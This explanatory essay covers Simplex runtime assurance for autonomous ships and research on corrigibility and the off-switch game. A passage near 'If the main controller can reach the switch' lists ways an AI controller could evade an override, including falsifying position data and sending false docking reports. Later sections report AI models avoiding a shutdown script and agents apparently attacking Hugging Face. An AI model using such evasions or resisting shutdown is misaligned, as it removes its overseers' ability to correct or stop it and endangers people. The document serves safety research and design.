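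*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) questions the common belief that software becomes more robust when engineers build it in several different ways. Instead of voting among versions, which tend to share failures, Simplex relies on one backup program that is simple enough to verify. If the backup has no errors, it cannot share the main controller's errors, although a bad sensor or a jammed rudder can still make both fail.

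### Sorting a list with an untrusted program

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. BubbleSort is slow but short enough to prove correct, while a faster program is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first and can rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then reads through the result once. If the items are out of order, or if the fast program misses a deadline, BubbleSort sorts the list. The output is correct even if the fast program fails, and it arrives quickly when that program works.

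A rudder order is harder to check than a sorted list, because a ship in traffic seldom has one correct rudder angle. Sha's solution is to check what state the order would put the system in. If the backup controller could still stabilise the system from that state, Simplex accepts the main controller's order without proof that it is correct. Otherwise, Simplex rejects it.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that Boeing based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle. Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because engineers had used and understood its control laws for over 25 years. That record is good evidence of reliability, but weaker than a proof.

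The backup controller can be less capable than the AI controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority, in that the AI controller proposes actions but its authority to take them depends on a check made while the system is running. A ship's backup might only need to turn away from danger and hold position, not find its way to port.

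### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A decision module cannot wait until the system breaks a safety limit, because by then it may have been too late to prevent it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The paper uses "runtime assurance" as a general term for systems that monitor a controller and alter its unsafe commands, and Simplex is one kind.

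*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) calls a state recoverable if the backup could take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. All such states make up the recoverable set. For a ship, the state includes at least its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. The definition has no time limit because, in general, nobody knows how long the backup will need to overcome the system's momentum.

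The decision module checks the ship every $\Delta t$ seconds. Each time, it calculates the states that the ship could reach under the main controller's current command. The main controller keeps its authority only if

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \Delta t} \cap U = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Reach}_{\Delta t} \subseteq R$$

where $U$ is the set of unsafe states and $R$ is the recoverable set. The first condition means that the ship cannot enter an unsafe state before the next check, and the second that it will still be recoverable when the check comes. In short, the module switches if the main controller could leave the recoverable set before the next check.

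If the ship is recoverable at one check and both conditions hold, it stays safe until the next check and is recoverable then too. If either condition fails, the backup takes over at once, while the ship is still recoverable, and keeps it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so a ship that starts in the recoverable set never becomes unsafe.

The proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands. It holds even if that controller has thousands of errors or always picks the most dangerous command available. This is the main reason to use Simplex with AI controllers, whose behaviour engineers can rarely predict in full. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also update the AI without repeating the proof.

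### A ship heading for a shoal

Suppose that a ship is heading straight for a shoal at 12 knots, or 6.17 metres per second. Its backup controller makes a hard turn and needs 600 metres to get clear. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works. If the ship keeps going straight during a switch that takes $t$ seconds, the switch must begin at a distance of at least

$$D = 600 + 6.17\,t \text{ metres}$$

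A 2-second automatic switch must begin about 612 metres away. A human takeover might need the same 2 seconds for the transfer, plus 30 seconds for a person to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do. That estimate is not pessimistic, since takeovers in simplified tests can last more than 20 seconds. At 32 seconds, the takeover must begin about 797 metres away.

The module also has to allow for the time between checks. If it checks once a second, the ship moves about 6 metres between checks. The module therefore has to switch if the ship is less than about 619 metres away at any check, because the ship could be inside the 612-metre line by the next one.

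| Speed | Automatic switch, 2 seconds | Human takeover, 32 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 knots | 606 m | 699 m |
| 12 knots | 612 m | 797 m |
| 18 knots | 619 m | 896 m |

The table assumes that the turn needs 600 metres at every speed and leaves out the allowance for checks. Increasing speed from 6 to 18 knots adds nearly 200 metres to the distance needed for a human takeover, but little to the distance needed for an automatic switch.

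The choice of backup can matter more than the time it takes to switch. A backup that could only stop the ship, slowing it by 0.02 metres per second every second, would need about 950 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). At 800 metres from the shoal, the turning backup could therefore still save the ship, but the stopping one could not. A system with several backup manoeuvres can keep the main controller in charge until only one of them would still work, then use that one.

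Distance alone is enough in this example only because the ship is heading straight for the shoal. A ship already turning away would need less room, so a real decision module has to use the ship's whole state.

### Finding the set

For simple systems, engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance. Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions that assign a number to every state. The number is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every state from which the backup may start. It cannot rise above zero while the backup is in control, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

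They found such functions for a water tank, which has one continuously changing quantity (the water level), and for a car that has to obey a stop sign, which has two. They checked the functions with a second program because the software that finds them can return wrong answers. A ship among other ships has far more variables. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), finding a suitable barrier function is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as problems grow. The backup for a Simplex design must also bring the system back in good time, so a function that proves only that it will get there eventually is not enough.

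Alternatively, the ship's computer can simulate the backup controller steering the ship from the state it is about to enter. If the simulated ship avoids every hazard and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, the starting state is recoverable. Proving that the small set is safe is much easier than finding every recoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues suggest, as safe sets, a standstill for ground vehicles and a holding circle for aeroplanes.

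For a ship, the simulation would have to end with the ship at anchor or with a working controller holding its position in open water, much like the fallback states in the MASS Code. A standstill would not be enough, because a ship drifts when its engine is stopped.

With simulation, the computer can add a new obstacle or a change in the weather without recalculating the whole set. But prediction errors grow the further ahead it simulates, and a loaded ship may need minutes to complete a manoeuvre that an aircraft finishes in seconds.

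### When the main controller gets control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original Simplex design, once the backup took over, it kept control permanently. That is safe but wasteful if the problem lasted only a moment.

A system could instead return control as soon as the danger has passed. In the shoal example, the backup would turn the ship a few degrees until the check succeeded, and the main controller might then turn it straight back. The rudder would swing back and forth while the ship zigzagged along the edge of its recoverable set. Engineers call this repeated switching "chatter", and it wears out the machinery.

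The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For example, the module might wait until the ship was 1,000 metres from the shoal and heading away. Other designs wait for a fixed time, for a computer to restart or for a person to assess the problem. Involving a person makes sense if the main controller may still have the fault, since it could otherwise steer for the shoal again. But that person could need much longer than 32 seconds, and the backup has to keep the ship safe throughout.

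### Neural networks on both sides of the switch

Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex for main controllers that are neural networks. It returns control to the network after an override and can retrain the network while the system runs, to make later overrides less common. Their examples include a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and a controller for an artificial pancreas.

Retraining is risky if it rewards the network only for avoiding overrides. The network could learn to stay away from danger, as intended, but it could also learn to exploit situations that the decision module misjudges. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to include runtime assurance in training as an open research question.

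*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance, so the backup can be a neural network too. At each step, the backup proposes a complete escape plan and a checker tests whether it is safe. If the backup fails to find a good new plan, the system can follow the last one that passed to safety. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the design is safe, then tried it on groups of robots and simulated F-16s. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

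This makes far more capable backups possible, but it relies on the checker. If the checker's simulation of the ship is wrong, it can approve a bad plan from a backup that nobody has verified, whereas a conventional Simplex backup has at least been tested.

### Related methods on the water

Maritime researchers have tried methods that resemble Simplex but change the main controller's commands gradually. *Solgenia* (2025) describes a test vessel for autonomous water taxis. The vessel's collision-avoidance software draws a circle around the boat and another around each tracked obstacle, and slows the boat as the distance between the circles shrinks. The method needs little enough computation to run on a small onboard computer, and it usually leaves time to brake smoothly. It has the most difficulty when an obstacle suddenly appears close to the boat.

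*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) studied safety filters, programs that adjust unsafe commands, for groups of uncrewed boats. Boats resolved their encounters more efficiently when they had both a filter and a behaviour based on the international collision regulations than when they had a filter alone. This fits how the regulations work, because if both vessels know which should give way, neither has to wait for an emergency and then guess what the other will do. A Simplex backup that ignored the regulations could steer a boat away from one ship and in front of another.

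### An override for unconscious pilots

The best-known Simplex system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, overrides human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map. If the path, plus a safety margin, would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

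In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet, flying at more than 400 knots, fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times to tell the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

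The instructor detected the problem and decided what to do within seconds. But he could only give orders by radio, and the pilot who needed to follow them was unconscious. Auto GCAS worked because it could move the aircraft's control surfaces itself.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, possibly because the manufacturer counted later. For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that F-16s crashed into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, causing 24 deaths.

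These figures are strong evidence that the system saves lives, but they do not measure how often it succeeds when a pilot needs it. That would require counting the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it took over unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, claims that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

### Acting late enough

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They did this because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

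In 1995, researchers tested how late an override should act to avoid being a nuisance. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds. Pilots can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

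A newer system, Guardrails, avoids the abrupt switch by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the software on a modified F-16. The backup's share of control ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. This share rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of its recoverable set. The Norwegian harbour boat's joystick also blended two commands, but the operator's share rose with time.

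The researchers ran 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. In some scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. These scenarios are unusually relevant to a controller that resists an override, but the pilot could resist only by moving the controls. The pilot could not alter the software, spend weeks looking for weaknesses in it, or falsify the altitude.

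### If the ship behaves differently from the model

The proof concerns a mathematical model, and the real ship may not match it. In the shoal example, suppose the 600-metre turn takes two minutes and the model leaves out a one-knot current towards the shoal. The current carries the ship about 62 metres further during the turn, and the ship runs aground even though the switch happened on time and the backup worked as designed.

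Designers can calculate a range of possible outcomes instead of a single path, and switch if any of them is unsafe. They can also add a fixed buffer. To allow for the current, the automatic switch would have to begin about 675 metres away. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the system is departing from its model and can trigger the switch even if the system's position still looks safe. It also uses a backup controller that tolerates larger errors in the model.

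All of these precautions make the system switch earlier, and switching too early interrupts normal voyages. Suppose that the ship's normal route points straight at the shoal until the ship is 700 metres away and then turns. An override with a threshold of 675 metres does not interrupt normal voyages, and it leaves the designer a 25-metre buffer for every other error, including errors in the satellite position. If the buffer has to be larger than that, the backup takes over on every trip. A human takeover that had to begin at 797 metres would interrupt every trip even without a buffer.

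An unnecessary hard turn in a busy channel can cause a collision. Crews might also turn off an override that acted on every voyage, as the F-16 pilot warned. On this route, reducing the uncertainty about the current would improve safety more than switching faster, because even an instantaneous switch would gain only about 12 metres.

### Shared sensors and machinery

Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware and state that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures. If a satellite receiver places the ship 150 metres further from the shoal than it is, both controllers and the decision module use the same wrong position. The module then still classifies the ship as recoverable long after it no longer is. If the rudder jams, the backup controller can't turn the ship any better than the main controller could.

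Auto GCAS checks that its components are sending signals and that their data are plausible, and it does not take over if a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked this protection and acted on a single bad sensor. But staying out is safe only if somebody competent is still flying. On a ship with nobody on board, a decision module that shut itself down would leave the AI in sole charge, so the module would need to enter a fallback state instead.

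*Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) proposes a second controller that uses only sensors its designers assume are free from attack. On a ship, the backup could have its own depth sounder and radar. An attacker who reached those sensors too would defeat both controllers.

### If no safe manoeuvre exists

Simplex can keep a ship inside its recoverable set but cannot bring it back from outside. A ship that leaves the dock with a damaged rudder may be outside the set from the start. A container falling off another vessel, or a motorboat coming out from behind a breakwater, can also put a ship outside it between two checks.

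Designers can include other vessels in the calculation by assuming limits on how they move. If they assume that every nearby boat might turn towards the ship at any moment, hardly any state in a crowded strait is recoverable, and the backup would be in charge most of the time. If they assume that every boat will hold its course, the guarantee fails as soon as one turns. The collision regulations make other ships more predictable, but they don't apply to floating objects such as containers.

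Two dangers can also require opposite manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate overrides for avoiding the ground and staying out of forbidden airspace. One design responds to the most urgent danger first, even though the aircraft may enter the forbidden area as a result. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. A ship between a shoal and an oncoming ferry has a similar problem, and the engineers would have to decide in advance which risk the backup should take.

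A manoeuvre can also be safe for the next few minutes but cause a problem later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems check for dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. It proposes checking high-level commands against the remaining route, restricted areas and resources. Without this check, an AI navigator could avoid every shoal but take a ship too far out to reach port on its remaining fuel, and the decision module would not intervene.

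### If the main controller can reach the switch

The proof covers every command that the main controller can give, but it assumes that the controller can affect the rest of the system only through those commands. If the main controller runs on the same computer as the decision module, an ordinary programming error could overwrite the module's memory. Sha therefore requires that the complex software be unable to corrupt the backup or the software around it. In the sorting example, the two programs run in separate virtual machines. Sha also suggests building the backup directly into a programmable chip, where a fault in the operating system cannot affect it.

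Deliberate interference is harder to prevent than accidental damage because an attacker can disable several safeguards at once. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) discusses a design called BFT++, in which an attack makes the main controllers crash and a backup quickly restores them. This works because the ship's momentum lets it go without control for a short time. But an AI controller trying to keep control would not need to break in, so nothing would make it crash.

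Such a controller would have several ways around a switch that it could not rewrite. If position data passed through its computer, it could falsify them. It could learn where the model was least accurate and steer there, for example to where the current was strongest. It could also exploit the conditions in which the override is inactive. Auto GCAS, for good reasons, does not take over during landings, aerial refuelling or flight at very low speeds. If a ship's override were inactive during docking and the AI could report that the ship was docking, the AI could turn the override off with a false report.

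F-16 pilots, who act as the main controller, trusted Auto GCAS partly because they could turn it off. An air force can reasonably give pilots that power because they are usually right and do not want to hit the ground. Giving an AI main controller the same switch would remove the safety guarantee. On an autonomous ship, only people should therefore have access to the off switch and the condition for returning control, through a channel that the AI cannot operate.

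Even a perfectly protected switch enforces only the limits that engineers have defined in terms of things the ship can measure. A decision module that checks only for charted shoals and radar contacts will let an AI take the cargo to the wrong port if the route is deep enough and clear of traffic.

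## The off-switch game: when a machine leaves the override open

A Simplex decision module protects a ship only if the main controller cannot interfere with it. Designers could also try to build a controller that has no incentive to interfere. That approach matters only for a controller that can foresee an override and act to prevent it, not for one that is merely faulty.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. They argue that almost any goal gives a machine a reason not to cooperate, because it can usually achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. They also think it unwise to build a machine that would resist if it could and then rely on restraints, which they compare to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A very intelligent machine might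 get around the restraints.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show when a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

### Act, switch off or ask

The game has two players, a human and a machine, and concerns one action that the machine could take. The machine's goal is to benefit the human, but it does not know exactly how much the human would value the action. It moves first and has three options:

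- It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose that a ship's navigation system is considering a short cut past a nature reserve. It puts the probability that the owner would be glad of the time saved at 0.7, which makes the short cut worth +10. Otherwise, the owner would strongly object to disturbing the reserve, and the short cut is worth −20. If the system simply goes ahead, the average result is

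$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$$

This is slightly better than switching off. But if it asks an owner who always judges correctly, the owner allows the short cut when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

Deferring gains 6, the average loss the owner prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine with this goal never loses by deferring to a human who judges correctly. It gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

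The machine gains by deferring to the human because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. A lightning strike can also stop a machine, but it is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. If a coin toss decided whether the short cut went ahead, deferring to the coin would be worth only 0.5, and the machine would do better to act. A machine can therefore have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from its owner.

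### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the short cut is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e$$

This is more than 1 when $e$ is below about 0.46, so the machine should defer even to someone only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. But the limit on $e$ falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

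| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A machine that is certain its action is worth +10 expects only $10(1-e)$ if it defers to a human who errs with probability $e$, so it does worse by deferring to anyone who can make a mistake. This holds whether or not its certainty is justified, so a machine that is wrong has the same incentive to bypass the human as one that is right, even though the override matters most when the machine is wrong.

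Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer its passenger an off switch. Their model of human error has people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about people than a constant $e$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs or errors.

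Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the machine more uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but less useful. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, as a ship's navigation system usually would.

The kind of error the owner makes also matters. If the owner approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting. The machine loses nothing by asking, even though the owner prevents nothing, so its willingness to ask is poor evidence that the owner provides any protection. The same would be true of a supervisor who approves requests from several ships without reading them.

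### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

The game assumes that the machine is already trying to benefit the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that giving a machine that goal is itself a difficult open problem. A ship's controller that only tries to save fuel has no reason to consider the master's opinion of the route, however unsure it is about the currents.

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would study the question. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and its uncertainty doesn't extend to that goal. The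 off-switch argument works only if the machine treats the human's decision as evidence about the goal itself.

It also matters whether the machine can get that evidence elsewhere. In the game, the human's decision is the only source, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. Suppose the navigation system could find out what the owner thinks of the reserve without asking and without losing any value. It could then get 7, while deferring to an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 5.7. Its best plan would be to disable the switch, find out what the owner thinks and then decide.

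### Compensating a machine for shutdown

Another approach is to make the machine indifferent to its off switch, whatever its goal. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person standing by with a detonator to destroy it. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosion happened.

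Soares and colleagues considered a machine with a shutdown button. The machine pursues its normal goal, $U_N$, until someone presses the button, and then pursues a shutdown goal, $U_S$. If shutting down is worth less to the machine than continuing, it gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth more, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers have to stop it.

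*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a machine the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped control, it would switch itself off. The paper argues that the risk of the machine manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. That seems optimistic for a ship at sea, where one dangerous manoeuvre could be enough to make the master shut the machine down.

Utility indifference instead adjusts the value of shutdown so that the machine expects the same either way. If someone presses the button, the machine receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

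$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

Here $a$ is what the machine does before anyone could press the button, and $E$ means the average it expects. A machine that expects 100 from completing its voyage and 20 from shutting down would receive an extra 80 if someone pressed the button. It would then expect 100 either way, so it would not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Unlike the off-switch game, this approach does not require the machine to share the human's goals or trust the human's judgement. It does require the designers to specify what counts as shutting down, which Soares and colleagues consider hard in itself. They ask, for example, whether a machine in charge of a building site should stop its heavy equipment immediately if that would endanger people nearby.

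They also found that an indifferent machine would do nothing to keep the override working. Suppose it writes the software for the equipment on the building site, and making the equipment obey the shutdown button takes slightly more effort. The machine would leave that part out, because the correction makes up for anything it loses in a shutdown. An indifferent controller on a ship would likewise make no effort to repair a broken stop circuit.

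The correction can also give the machine a reason to press its own button. In another example, the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if it just watches. Suppose it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value when the button isn't pressed is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same value when the arm presses it. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about possibilities might solve this, but that the failure to maintain the override would be harder to fix.

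They concluded that they had no complete solution, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a reason. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of their requirements across a class of problems in which the machine can, among other things, tamper with its own rewards. The machine must shut down on command, not prevent the command, not cause it, build only machines that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Because the proof covers a class of problems, it does not rule out a reward function that works for one ship with limited options.

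### Learning without learning to avoid the switch

A machine that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, and it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

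Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice of action, not as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. In Q-learning, the robot estimates an action's value by assuming it will make the best available choice next, so a forced action does not make the estimate worse in the long run. In another method, Sarsa, the robot uses the action it actually takes next, so it learns that situations with interruptions are worth less. They corrected this by having Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

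The proof assumes that the reward function is correct, that the robot's world has a finite number of situations, and that the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often. It also requires the button to fail some of the time at first, with the probability that a press works rising towards 1. If the button always worked, the robot might never learn what to do in the situations where people stop it. A company could accept an unreliable button in a simulator, but not on a ship with people in the water ahead.

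Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealised planner that no real computer could run, so the idea is not limited to simple learners. They left open whether it extends to every learning method. A more practical objection is that the machine learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for an interruption, for example by giving a shoal more room in case the master takes over. They recognise this problem for scheduled interruptions, where people would want the machine to get ready, and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

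### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the machine knows nothing relevant that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

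| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell whether it has legacy or modern code. The person's best response is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of 1.75. This works because legacy code can do little harm and the person knows that any request is about modern code.

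If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. This suggests that a ship's software should send the master its reasons along with its request. But Garber and colleagues showed that limited communication can make a machine defer less often, as can giving the human more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks a person who knows only the first digit of the version number. It asks a person who knows the full number about only one of the two kinds of code, because the extra knowledge makes a better division of the work possible.

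Garber and colleagues see reason for concern even if the machine bypasses the human only when this benefits the human. The values in the game may leave out some of what people care about, so the best strategy in the game may not be the best one for them. They also say they do not know how often their examples occur in practice. Their game has a single round and assumes that asking costs nothing. They report that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result requires this assumption. In the short-cut example, if waiting for an answer costs 2, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 31 per cent instead of 46. If it costs 6, deferring is not worthwhile even to a perfect judge.

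More recent models include such costs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The original game is the special case in which the human always oversees. The machine asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about the human's goals. It therefore doesn't need the right degree of uncertainty, but a badly chosen reward could teach it not to ask.

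*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the machine and the human private information and attaches a penalty to both asking and overseeing. In its off-switch problem, a machine can make oversight less valuable by asking too often. If it asks about good and bad proposals alike and the human cannot tell them apart, the human must either let both through or stop both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also focuses on what the players' choices reveal. It criticises an earlier version of the game for representing an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result, since people rarely make mistakes on purpose.

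### Do machines resist shutdown?

Philosophers disagree about how strong a machine's incentive to resist shutdown would be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Elliott Thornley's theorem about a machine that can make its shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed. Under six assumptions, the machine will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. One assumption is that the machine does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

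Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Thornley's side can reply that this assumes the machine cares about people's wishes, which designers do not yet know how to guarantee.

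Thorstad limits his argument to machines whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His argument is less reassuring for ships, because most useful overrides at sea would be more ordinary. A master may want to stop a ship because of a doubtful radar echo, and that request is much weaker evidence of danger than a desperate warning.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when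 the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad also cites a test by Google DeepMind researchers in which the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to shut down. He concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance, and he warns against generalising from a single task that involved no serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory, or sequence of an agent's steps, into a shutdown test, which would let researchers check many more tasks.

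His caution is reasonable, but the results still matter for ships. An unfinished task was apparently enough to make the models avoid shutdown, with no need for a survival instinct. A navigation system with orders to reach port might also treat a stop command as an obstacle, unless its designers clearly gave the command priority. Clearer wording helped, but it cannot replace a separate override channel.

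As a remedy, Thornley has proposed training machines to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in small computer games where an agent collects coins and can press a button to play for longer. In Thorstad's example, the button extends a game from two steps to five. An ordinary learner presses it to collect more coins. An agent with the new training chooses between the two lengths at random, then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

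Thorstad's main objection is that the agent chooses at random even if the longer game offers far more coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the method does not guarantee cooperation, because the machine treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to it. This approach does not require a machine that already serves human interests, but it relies on the machine's own predictions, which may be wrong.

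### An answer before the action

In the off-switch game, the human always answers before the action takes effect. A machine that waits gives people as much time as they need, because the harm cannot begin while they are deciding. But many systems act first, and people find out later. In July 2026, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of an attack that had hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, days earlier.

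A ship keeps moving while its controller waits for a human decision, so the controller has to ask while there is still room to follow either answer. It can do this for a change of route ten minutes ahead, but not for a sudden turn to avoid a motorboat. People have to decide in advance what the controller may do in such cases, and they need an override that works without its cooperation if it does something else.

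The game also gives switching off a value of zero, although stopping a ship can be dangerous. Suppose that the owner in the short-cut example judges perfectly, but that stopping the navigation system would leave the ship drifting in a traffic lane, an outcome valued at −20. Deferring is then worth $7 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, no more than acting. If the ship can instead enter a fallback state valued at −2, deferring is worth 6.4. A safe fallback state therefore gives a machine that shares the owner's goals a stronger reason to allow an override.
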